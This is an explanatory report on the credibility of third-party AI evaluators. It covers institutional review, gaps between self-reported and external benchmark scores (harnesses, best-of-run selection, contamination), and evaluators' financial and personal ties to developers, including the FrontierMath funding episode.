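# Can third-party AI evaluators be credible without institutional review?

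## What third-party evaluators do and what counts as institutional review

An AI evaluation tests an AI model, or a product built around one, to find out what it can do, how it behaves or what harm it could cause. Developers, the companies that build and release AI models, test their own systems. Third-party evaluators (evaluators, for short) are organisations that test a developer's systems but are not part of that developer. They range from government institutes with large staffs to single consultants.

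Governments, business customers and the press give weight to an evaluator's findings because the evaluator did not build the system. A few US states have also begun to recognise evaluators in law as independent verification organisations (IVOs), which a public authority licenses or designates. Yet evaluators mostly decide for themselves what to publish, often without prior review by a regulator, accreditor or journal.

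### From a question to a published claim

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) sets out the steps of an evaluation in order. It is a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. The evaluator first decides why it is testing. It then defines what it wants to measure, which the guide calls the construct, and picks tasks and a scoring method that fit the definition.

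The guide mentions a model's ability to answer graduate-level science questions as one construct. Suppose a university wants to know whether a new model could help its doctoral students, so an evaluator tests this ability. It defines the construct as correctly answering four-option multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology without internet access. It collects 200 such questions, and a program compares the model's choices with the answer key. The model gets 150 right, or 75%, where guessing would give about 25%. With 200 questions, the standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 200), or about three percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 69% to 81%. The evaluator can now publish the claim that this version of the model, under these settings, correctly answers about three quarters of graduate-level science questions of this type.

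If a journalist wrote that the model has the scientific ability of a graduate student, the test would give little support for the claim, because doctoral students also design experiments and operate instruments, and the test covered neither. This is a problem of method validity, which is whether a test measures what people take its results to show.

Even the narrow claim can be wrong in ways the 75% does not reveal. The model may have seen the questions in its training data. The scoring program may have counted refusals as errors. The company hosting the model may have served a degraded version. Open-ended questions add another source of error, because a second language model often grades the answers, and it produces a score whether or not anyone has calibrated it. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes how domain experts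 write the marking scheme and the institute then calibrates the automatic grader against scores from human experts.

### Who does the testing

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, in *Independent Evaluations* (2024), accepted that developers' internal testing benefits from access to relevant material and was then more mature than independent evaluation. It also warned that organisations may judge themselves more leniently than outsiders would.

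A developer can instead hire a contractor, who works to a scope and deadline that the developer has agreed to and paid for. An outside body chooses its own questions, and either uses the public version of the model or negotiates for better access. Both are third parties because neither belongs to the developer, but they differ in how independent they are of it. In *Assessing AI*, Bogen (2025) rates self-assessment as low independence and a check by a credible and reasonably disinterested party as medium. High independence means that nobody limits what the evaluators look into or how they describe what they find.

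Evaluations that need a developer's cooperation rarely reach the top of that scale. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers typically invite or pay evaluators to do this work, and that the developer controls the terms either way. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic committed to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access close to that of employees.

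Evaluators differ in how they are organized and what they test. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. It is funded mainly by donations and has taken no funding from AI companies, though the companies give it free use of their models. Apollo Research is a company known for testing whether models deceive the people who run them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models before and after release and gives away Inspect, the software it uses to write its tests. Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models runs HELM, which puts many models through the same tests and scores them on several measures. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) classes the center as an evaluation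 provider, alongside independent laboratories and auditors.

The smallest evaluators are teams of a few people with no institution behind them. Limited hardware is a familiar constraint for such teams. A researcher at Failure-First, a project that runs automated safety tests on language models, chose a very small model, qwen3:1.7b, to grade answers because it ran fast on the limited hardware available.

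### Testing, auditing and oversight

People often use "evaluation", "audit" and "assurance" interchangeably, as Bogen observed, and the public can easily credit an evaluator with more than it did. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) distinguish the terms in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Evaluation is any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation that operates it. Verification confirms whether a specific claim is true. In an audit, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to assure others that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. Oversight also requires the power to act on a finding, for instance by delaying a release.

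METR made much the same distinction about its own work in 2024. Some people had taken its early tests of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for audits, but METR said it had audited neither and described the work as informal pilots or research collaborations. Non-disclosure agreements covered all of it, so METR had neither the right nor the duty to share its findings outside the companies, and nobody had formally agreed that the findings would inform release decisions. The testing was also partial. METR could not fine-tune GPT-4, and this further training on chosen examples can bring out abilities that ordinary prompting misses. It also did not have the version that OpenAI finally released, which could take in longer texts and was better at solving problems.

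METR has since reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first audits by their definition, though at the lowest of their four levels of assurance, where the auditor still relies heavily on what the company provides.

### Two gaps

One gap is between what a developer claims about its model and what outsiders have tested. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) acknowledges that several AI companies have published sophisticated and transparent evaluations of their own models, but objects that the evaluator and the evaluated are still the same entity, which better methods cannot change. At a workshop covered in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation firm Humane Intelligence, described the usual practice: "companies write their own tests and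 they grade themselves".

Regulation provides for self-assessment more often than for independent assessment. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) covers 136 legal and policy provisions, of which ninety provide for self-assessment and thirty allow assessment by an independent third party, with some overlap. Brundage and colleagues report that British and American government testers found safety problems that developers then fixed before release. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, accepts that outside assessments can help confirm safety claims and supply expertise a company lacks.

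The other gap is that an evaluator can make claims without anyone having checked the evaluator. In the Failure-First case, a small example, nobody had calibrated qwen3:1.7b before the project used it as a grader, yet a paper treated its verdicts as comparable to human annotation. The project later traced the problem to having no formal process for qualifying evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues state as a general rule that an IVO cannot credibly certify its own evaluators, methods or designation.

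The case against developers grading their own models applies only in part to third-party evaluators, because an evaluator does not lose sales when a model does badly. But it may still want another contract or invitation, or want to be right about a danger it has warned of for years. Kalkar and colleagues also worry that evaluators and developers' staff move in the same circles and think alike about which risks matter. Evaluators can also make mistakes without any such motive, as Failure-First did in its choice of grader.

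### What a review can check

Closing the second gap takes external validation, a check of a result by someone who did not produce it. Another laboratory may rerun the test. The evaluator may ask an expert to read the draft and then identify that expert in the report as a named reviewer. Such checks can be thorough, but they happen only when someone chooses to make them. Institutional review is a standing process by which another body checks an evaluator or its work. It takes several forms:

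- In peer review, a journal or conference sends a paper to experts in the field, who judge its methods and reasoning before publication.
- In accreditation, an authorised body formally recognises that an organisation is competent and impartial for a stated kind of work.
- In a proficiency test, several evaluators measure the same thing and the organiser compares each result with a reference value.
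- In licensing or designation, a public authority decides who may act as an evaluator for a legal purpose.
- In inspection, a supervisor examines an evaluator's files and finished work. The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board does this to firms that audit public companies, and can discipline them.

These forms do different jobs, because an evaluator's credibility has four parts.

| Part of credibility | What a reader wants to know | Forms of review that bear on it most |
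|---|---|---|
| Competence | Can the evaluator choose, run and interpret a valid test? | Proficiency tests and accreditation; peer review for a single study |
| Independence | Could money, ties or reliance on someone's goodwill have bent the findings? | Accreditation, licensing and inspection, where the rules cover such ties |
| Openness | Can an outsider see what the evaluator did, and repeat it? | Peer review, where the journal asks for methods and data |
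| Accountability | What happens to the evaluator if the report is careless or misleading? | Inspection, and the loss of a licence or accreditation |

An evaluator can have one part of credibility and lack another. The METR team that evaluated GPT-4 had the skill to test it but had signed away the right to publish. Failure-First has been open about a lapse in its own competence.

Independence depends on more than whether developers pay the evaluator. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) requires that evaluators can use their own judgement and report their findings without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies their infrastructure, such as computing power and access to models. It also requires the capability to run and repeat the tests and the continuity to keep doing so. The paper describes a joint exercise by government institutes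 in 2025 in which Kenyan researchers built tasks on fraud and phishing, translated test data into Kiswahili and earned co-authorship of the report. No document shows that Kenya ran the models. An accreditor who checked only for developers' money would not object to this arrangement, even though it is unclear whether the Kenyan team could have repeated the test alone.

### Two positions

In interviews for Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* (July 2026), Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN and Shea Brown, founder of the AI assurance firm BABL AI, both argued that evaluators need outside accreditation. Sullivan said there will "always be the perception of loss of impartiality" when the client pays for the verdict, so accreditors have to oversee audit firms and hold them to the rules. Fathom takes his point to be that someone outside the relationship must validate an evaluator's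 independence. Brown said clients cannot tell who is able to do the work, even from an impressive LinkedIn profile, so he would build accreditation first. Both men work in the industry and would benefit from accreditation that kept out weaker rivals. Brundage and colleagues go further and propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the accounting board, with power to revoke accreditation.

The opposing view is that an evaluator can earn trust without a reviewing body, by publishing its methods so others can check them and by building a record of being right. This is more a practice than a developed theory. METR and HELM became known through published research, without an accreditor's approval, and Fathom concedes that the field now relies on reputation and personal networks.

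Written defences of this view tend to cover only part of it. In *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI*, Forum AI says that it uses no anonymous raters and calls its experts' public reputations a "structural safeguard", arguing that people who have spent decades building a name will resist quiet pressure in order to keep it. This argument supports relying on reputation but does not address open methods. The US telecommunications agency made part of the case for openness when it held that disclosing an audit's scope and method is critical to credibility, especially while tests vary and are not standardised, but it also wanted criteria for auditors.

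The two sides disagree most about who will check an evaluator's work when nobody is required to. Publication lets a reader find a mistake, but the reader also needs skill, time and often access to a model that the public cannot use. Brundage and colleagues add that many details relevant to safety are legitimately confidential, so even an evaluator that wanted to publish them could not. Reviewing bodies, in turn, need a standard to review against. Brown himself called the field "still the Wild West", and the AI Security Institute judged early on that the science was too young for an evaluation to certify a system as safe. An accreditor that started before the methods had settled might reward little more than good paperwork.

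## How self-reported results differ from externally checked ones

A self-reported result is one that an organization produces and publishes without an outside check. Developers publish many such results when they release a model, and outsiders sometimes run the same tests soon afterwards. The two scores may agree or differ by tens of points. The two sides have often tested under different conditions, which alone can change a score a great deal, so a wide gap does not necessarily mean that the developer exaggerated.

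In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra received two scores, 100% and 70.3%, on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules and goals the model must work out by playing. The higher score appears in *Results*, a list kept by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026) quotes the foundation's lower figure. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the model reached 100% only with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. The 70.3% came from the standard setup. ARC Prize verified both scores, so self-reporting does not explain the difference of nearly thirty points.

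### Tools, memory and computing power

A harness is the software around a model that determines which tools the model can use and how much it remembers from one step to the next. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, about an earlier model in the same line, describes the foundation's two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can reuse earlier work. GPT-6 Astra scored at most 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter.

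Being able to remember its own earlier thinking helped the model most. More computing power does not explain the difference, since the 99.9% run cost about $19,000 and the 62.7% run about $26,000. ARC Prize also varied the reasoning effort, a setting for how much a model thinks before it acts. With the effort set to "none", the model still scored 96.7% through the adapter, 34 points above its best result in the Standard harness.

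ARC Prize treats the two scores as measures of different things. The Standard harness compares models under the same conditions, while the adapter measures how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that anyone who pays for OpenAI's programming interface can use those features, so a software company choosing a model may care more about the adapter score.

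Comparing scores from different harnesses is misleading. Many news outlets compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, although only the 7.8% came from the Standard harness. TNW admitted that its launch coverage had done this. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, which is still an enormous improvement over 7.8%. ARC Prize's results list shows 99.95% for GPT-6 and 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in the same column, so readers need to know which setup produced each number.

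The program that marks the answers can also change a score. In a small demonstration in *AuditKIT* (2026), three open models labelled 100 short texts as positive or negative. The scorer first accepted only replies that nearly matched the expected label, and Llama-3.1-8B got 93% while the larger Llama-2-13b got 58%. When the researchers added a step that picks the label out of a longer reply, the lowest-scoring model became competitive with the others, although the models' outputs had not changed. With only 100 texts, the remaining differences were not statistically significant.

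An older dispute, over OpenAI's model o3, had several of these causes. When OpenAI demonstrated o3 in December 2024, it reported a score of just over 25% on FrontierMath, a set of new, unpublished mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI had compiled with OpenAI's funding. According to Fortune (2025), Epoch AI put earlier models such as GPT-4 below 2%. When Epoch AI tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10%.

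Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a more powerful harness or given the model more computing time. OpenAI had also used an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI used a later set of 290. The model had changed too, because OpenAI had tuned the released version for cost and speed. Nobody can say how many of the fifteen points each difference accounts for. OpenAI's December results had included a lower-bound score close to Epoch AI's, and gizmotechguru's *Behind the Numbers* (2025) accepted that the gap did not mean OpenAI had lied. Even so, customers who had read of a score of about 25% received a model that scored 10% in Epoch AI's test.

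Meta caused similar confusion in the same month, when it admitted to publicising scores from a version of Llama 4 that differed from the one it gave to developers. It denied artificially boosting the scores. Forlini (2026) recalled in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said the company had "fudged" them.

Kalkar and colleagues propose that official evaluators guard against this by limiting each finding to the version, components and conditions tested. A new version would need a new review. Under that rule, OpenAI's 25% result would no longer have applied once the company changed o3 for release.

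### Choosing among runs

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same model can get different scores on the same test. A developer that runs the test several times and publishes the highest score will overstate the model's ability, even if it conducted every run properly.

Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 50% on a 500-question test. The standard error of one run is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 500), or about 2.24 percentage points. The highest of ten independent, normally distributed results is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true value, which is about 3.4 points here. A developer that runs the test ten times and publishes the best result can therefore expect to report about 53.4%. This can happen without dishonesty, because the team may sincerely regard the weaker runs as failed attempts.

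| Number of runs | Expected overstatement if only the best is published |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 1.3 points |
| 5 | 2.6 points |
| 10 | 3.4 points |
| 20 | 4.2 points |

The calculation assumes that the runs are fully independent, as they would be if the model had an even chance on each question every time. Real models answer some questions correctly in every run and others never. If the model always gets 200 of the 500 questions right, always gets 200 wrong and has an even chance on the other 100, its accuracy is still 50%, but the standard error between runs falls to one point. The best of ten runs then overstates accuracy by about 1.5 points. A developer can avoid the problem by publishing the average of all its runs and the number of runs. With ten fully independent runs, the average has a standard error of only 0.7 points.

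When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its announcement stated that "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort", meaning that it tried several levels of reasoning effort and reported the best score. The effect on ARC-AGI-3 was small. ARC Prize tested six levels with the adapter and got scores from 96.7% to 99.9%, with an average of 98.3%. OpenAI's draft for journalists listed 98.6%, the same score ARC Prize measured at maximum effort. The live announcement listed 99.99%, close to the 99.9% ARC Prize measured at the "high" level, two steps below maximum. OpenAI may have switched to the level that happened to score best, though it described the change as normal checking before publication.

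Other figures changed after publication. Forlini compared archived copies of the announcement and found that Astra's hallucination rate, a measure of how often it makes things up, went from 4.2% to 2% and back. The score for a rival model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, on the hardest tier of FrontierMath went from 87.8% to 78% and then up to 83%. OpenAI also raised its older model's score on a cybersecurity test from 5.5% to 11.5%, then said it might reverse the change because the higher score came from a reasoning level that customers could not buy.

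OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points and that its corrections were meant to give the best estimate of each model's performance. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy raised the possibility of "benchmaxxing", or rerunning a test under different conditions to get a higher score. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads evaluation research at Snorkel AI, was not surprised by the changes, because model versions and settings often shift in the last days before a launch.

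The archived copies do not record how many runs OpenAI made, so they cannot settle the question. Noise of a few points would not explain a fall of nearly ten in the Fable 5.1 score. But OpenAI usually takes rivals' scores from published leaderboards, so it may have changed its source rather than rerun the test. Several edits also went against Astra. Two Anthropic models gained between one and two points on a healthcare test, and the higher cybersecurity score for the older model made the new one look like less of an advance. Chen suggested that companies should say what they changed in an assessment whenever they revise a score. Such a note would have let readers tell a correction from a more favourable rerun.

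### Choosing which tests to report

A developer can also choose which test results to publish. Suppose two equally good models each take the same twenty 500-question tests once, with a true accuracy of 50% on all of them. The difference between their scores on each test has a standard error of about 3.2 points. If one model's developer publishes only the five tests on which it did best against the other, its average lead will be about 3.8 points. An outsider could repeat those five tests, find that the lead had disappeared, and still not know about the other fifteen.

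A model's performance varies from test to test, so the choice of which results to publish can change the overall picture even when every published number is right. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* introduced the model as the most intelligent in the world and led with near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3, FrontierMath and a cybersecurity test. Artificial Analysis, which runs its own tests on many developers' models, gave it 61 on an index that combines several of those tests. TNW reported that this matched the score of the model it replaced and was five points behind Fable 5.1. Astra did better than its predecessor on long knowledge-work tasks, but worse on banking support, scientific programming and reasoning over long texts. The two accounts are compatible because they mostly cover different abilities.

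The same term can also refer to different measurements in self-reported and externally checked results. OpenAI reported a hallucination rate of 4.2% for Astra on an internal test, while Artificial Analysis reported 51%. Artificial Analysis looks only at questions the model fails to answer correctly, and measures how often it guesses instead of declining to answer. A model that answers nearly every question correctly could therefore have a high rate and still make few false statements. The meaning of OpenAI's 4.2% is less clear. Reuel and Hardy complained that the system card, the technical document OpenAI published with the model, gave hardly any details of the test and left out even the number of questions.

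A missing result is harder to interpret than a high one. According to EconoTimes (2026), OpenAI reported no score for Astra on GDPval, its own test of professional work. The omission matters because OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence partly by economically valuable work. The company may have skipped the test, or run it and left out a disappointing score. Outsiders can partly fill the gap by testing the released model themselves, and Artificial Analysis did find a lower score than before on a test weighted towards economically useful tasks. But finding out whether OpenAI already knew this would require access to internal records, which METR has had at Anthropic when reviewing that company's risk reports.

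It is easiest to see what developers leave out by comparing many of them. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel et al., 2025) compared coverage of topics such as bias, privacy, environmental costs and labour in 186 reports that developers issued with their models and 183 evaluations published after release. Developers reported little on these topics, and their reporting on bias and environmental impact had declined over time. Academics, nonprofits and other outsiders tested for bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and rigorously.

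But outsiders could not do all of the evaluation, because only the developer knows where its training data came from, what its computing infrastructure consumed or how it employed the people who moderate content. In interviews, developers' staff said that such disclosures often got low priority unless customers or regulators wanted them. Kalkar and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that developers limit what evaluators can learn about a model's effects on society. On these subjects, self-reported and external results often can't be compared, because only the developer has the information and it has not published it.

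Outside coverage is uneven even in ordinary capability testing. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) proposes rating each area of testing from 0 to 2 by how far outsiders have checked it. An area gets 0 if developers reported all of its scores, 1 if outsiders have covered some of the relevant tests or models, and 2 if they have covered several. A high rating shows that outside scores exist, but the scale does not measure how closely they match the developers' own.

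### Test questions seen in training

Developers train language models on vast amounts of text from the internet, which can include published test questions and their answers. A model may then recall an answer it could not have worked out. This can happen by accident, and the developer may not notice.

For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang and colleagues (2024) wrote more than a thousand new problems to match the style and difficulty of GSM8k, a popular public set of school mathematics problems, and tested many models on both sets. Some models scored up to eight percentage points lower on the new problems, and several families of models did worse on them at almost every size. The most advanced models mostly did about as well on both sets.

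An outsider who repeats a developer's test can detect selective reporting or a favourable setup, but not memorisation. If the model has memorised the answers, the outsider's score will match the developer's and both will be too high. Detecting memorisation requires new questions, so Epoch AI filled FrontierMath with unpublished problems. Artificial Analysis likewise added more private test sets to its index in September 2026 to make gaming harder. However, other researchers cannot inspect private questions for mistakes.

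### When the outside test is wrong

In July 2026, OpenAI objected to a low score from an outside evaluator, ARC Prize, which had given GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI said in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the result was puzzling because the same model had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics, and had beaten the video game Pokémon FireRed.

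GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on ARC-AGI-3 with the official harness and 38.3% with OpenAI's own. OpenAI blamed the official harness for the lower score. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026), a Chinese report on OpenAI's announcement, that harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once a conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's harness kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them. With this harness, the model wrote about a sixth as much text and solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the public leaderboard had solved more than the first.

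OpenAI had a commercial reason to look for the fault. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had just set a record of 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, and a score of 38.3% would beat it. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, still accepted settings of this kind. He ruled out harnesses made specially for the test but allowed general features available to every customer. He acknowledged that using different settings for different developers could make comparisons uneven, but found this acceptable if everyone clearly reported the settings and the cost. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* read this as a concession that the official test had put OpenAI at a disadvantage. Chollet did not say so outright, but by September ARC Prize was testing GPT-6 Astra with and without such settings.

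The 7.8% figure was a fair report of how the model did with a minimal interface that was the same for everyone, but it was far too low as an estimate of what the model could do for a customer using OpenAI's standard features. An evaluator that knows a model less well than its developer can easily make this kind of mistake. Understating what a model can do in a safety test may do more harm than overstating it in an advertisement.

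OpenAI's explanation accounted for only part of the gap. OpenAI got 13.3% with the official harness, while ARC Prize had published 7.8%, and the two settings cannot explain that difference. The choice of games might explain it, since ARC Prize bases its main scores on a semi-private set, whereas OpenAI demonstrated its harness on a game from the foundation's public website.

A gap between a self-reported score and an external one says little about honesty unless both tests used the same model version, harness, questions and scoring program. Scores can agree closely when these conditions match, as OpenAI's 99.99% and ARC Prize's 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra did, although scores so near the maximum have little room to differ. Chance can also explain a difference of up to about six points between two single runs of the 500-question test in the earlier example. A larger difference suggests that one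 side made an error or picked a favourable run, and finding out which side requires comparing the records of both runs question by question.

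## Who pays the evaluator and what ties it has to developers

Payment and personal ties can bias an evaluator's report even when it contains no fraud. An evaluator makes many small decisions during a test, such as which harness to use, how many runs to make, whether an odd answer counts as a refusal, and how strongly to word the summary. Often several choices are defensible, and someone who hopes to work for the same developer again can choose the option that favors the developer each time without writing anything false, and may not notice the pattern.

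A developer can also get a flattering result from unbiased evaluators by hiring several and publishing only the most favourable report, just as it can by publishing only the best of several runs.

### When leniency pays

A simple inequality describes the temptation. Let V be the value of future business with the developer, g the amount by which a lenient report raises the chance of being rehired, d the chance that somebody detects the leniency, and L the loss to the evaluator if they do. Leniency pays when

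V × g > d × L

A hypothetical evaluator could earn another $500,000 from a developer if rehired. A lenient report raises its chance of being rehired by 30 percentage points, so leniency is worth $150,000 in expected income. If caught, the evaluator would lose $2 million in other work. At a 5% chance of being caught, the expected loss is $100,000, so the evaluator makes more money by being lenient. At a 10% chance, the expected loss rises to $200,000, and the evaluator makes more by being honest. The break-even point is 7.5%.

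| Invented case | Gain from leniency | Expected cost | Does leniency pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | $150,000 | $100,000 | Yes |
| Chance of detection doubles to 10% | $150,000 | $200,000 | No |
| Detection at 10%, but the evaluator has only $1 million to lose | $150,000 | $100,000 | Yes |
| Detection at 10%, and the evaluator also hopes to sell the developer $1.5 million of other services | $600,000 | $200,000 | Yes |
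| The developer has no say in who gets the next contract | $0 | $100,000 | No |

Most evaluators do not make this calculation, and many would refuse the money if they did. But developers choose whom to hire again. If they keep dropping strict evaluators, lenient ones will end up with most of the work, even if no evaluator changes its standards. V may also be something other than a fee, such as early access to the next model for a nonprofit or a job for an individual.

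### Credit ratings before 2008

Kalkar and colleagues use credit rating agencies as a warning for AI. Banks that issued bonds paid the agencies to judge how likely the bonds were to default. A bank that did not get the top rating, AAA, from one agency could take its securities to another, so each agency had a reason to be generous. The agencies gave top ratings to securities built on risky mortgages, and investors relied on those ratings until the housing market collapsed. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated AAA in 2006 later lost that rating.

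Payment was one cause of the bad ratings. Another was that the rating agencies' models underestimated how far house prices could fall across the whole country at once. The two problems made each other worse, because an agency that adopted a more cautious model would have lost business to its rivals. A bad rating could also go unnoticed for years.

The US government had designated these credit rating agencies, which made their ratings more valuable to banks but left the banks free to choose the rater. Licensing AI evaluators could have the same result unless it also changes who picks them.

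### The kinds of tie

Fees are the most obvious tie between evaluators and developers. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research says evaluators should receive a fair market price until the field has better arrangements. It refuses payment that depends on the outcome, and takes no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. These rules remove the crudest incentives, but the developer still decides whether to hire the evaluator again.

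Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture on similar terms. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in building evaluation capacity over five years. Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, although it thinks the money should come from pooled or government sources, which do not yet exist. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. A firm of Accenture's size could survive losing the evaluation contract, but publishing a damning report on a product it has given its own staff would still be awkward.

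Free model access is a payment in kind. METR receives free tokens, the units of text by which developers bill for the use of their models. Some free use is hard to object to, because an evaluator has to run a model to test it. But METR also uses the tokens for its general research and engineering, and would otherwise have to buy them.

An evaluator that owns shares in a developer has a direct interest in that developer's success, but shareholdings can also make an evaluator too harsh. Anthropic invested in Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, in April 2025. In November 2026, OpenAI named Goodfire one of its embedded evaluators. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and could gain from a bad report on it. Bak-Coleman (2026) pointed out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the standard many evaluators follow would require Goodfire to disclose Anthropic's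 stake, if Anthropic still holds it, but would not bar the arrangement. The public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

That standard is AEF-1, a 19-page document from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations. It asks whether anyone working on an evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor at the same time. Bak-Coleman objects that this leaves out people who have just left a developer or are about to join one. He gives three cases:

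- Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion, and later co-wrote an evaluation by the nonprofit Transluce that covered OpenAI's GPT-4o.
- Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and contributed to a METR report that assessed OpenAI. The report's AEF-1 checklist does not mention his recent job.
- One person who worked on METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job.

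The third case is known because METR disclosed it. The AEF-1 checklist in the same report still correctly recorded "No" for simultaneous employment.

Family ties raise the same difficulty. METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that one of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended.

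Evaluators and developers also share offices. METR works from Constellation, a research centre that also hosts some developers' staff. Six METR employees have worked inside Anthropic, on the company's equipment, since October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They can see far more there than an outsider could, but they will also get to know the people whose work they are judging, which makes it harder to write a severe report.

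### FrontierMath

Epoch AI sold FrontierMath, its set of mathematics problems, to OpenAI, whose models it tested. The investor Nat Friedman paid for a pilot. To build the full set, Epoch AI approached several funders and reached an agreement with OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the terms. OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems, and had access to them and their solutions, apart from a small holdout set. Epoch AI could test any company's model on the problems and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

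Epoch AI also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement in its FrontierMath benchmark. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024, but did not get permission until shortly before OpenAI unveiled its model o3 on 20 December. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* recounts that OpenAI then used o3's score of about 25% in its marketing. The first four versions of Epoch AI's paper did not mention OpenAI. The fifth, dated 20 December, thanked the company for its support but did not explain that OpenAI owned the problems.

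In January 2025 a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, drew wide attention to the arrangement. More than 60 mathematicians had helped write the problems under non-disclosure agreements and strict rules to prevent leaks, such as not discussing the problems by email. Many believed that only Epoch AI would hold the answers, and did not know that OpenAI was paying.

Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI replied to the post that this had been a mistake. The contract had barred Epoch AI from naming its funder or revealing that OpenAI had access to most of the problems, and he thought Epoch AI should have refused those terms. Epoch AI had told some of the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, but not which one. He added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems.

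Several commenters wanted that promise in writing. One of the mathematicians doubted that even a written promise would help, because nobody outside OpenAI could check whether the company had kept it. Others considered the promise too narrow, because a developer that holds the problems can make a model better suited to the test without training on it. The developer can test each experimental version of the model on the problems and keep the changes that raise the score, an opportunity OpenAI's rivals did not have.

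Besiroglu also mentioned the holdout set, which was meant to let Epoch AI check OpenAI's results independently. But Epoch AI's lead mathematician wrote at about the same time that the set was still in development. He believed OpenAI's 25% score was genuine but said Epoch AI could not vouch for it yet. In its own statement, Epoch AI described a nearly finished set of 50 problems and said OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions.

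Nobody in the discussion produced evidence that OpenAI had trained on the problems. Epoch AI later published a much lower score for the released version of o3, even though OpenAI was its client. The harm came mainly from secrecy, because for two months people who read about FrontierMath had no way to know that OpenAI, which had the record score, also owned the test.

Epoch AI promised to disclose sponsorship and data access from then on. Its *Support us* page now lists donors, dates and amounts. The largest donor is Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder whose listed grants since June 2022 total nearly $48 million. They include $70,000 in March 2025 to improve FrontierMath.

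### METR's rules and its critics

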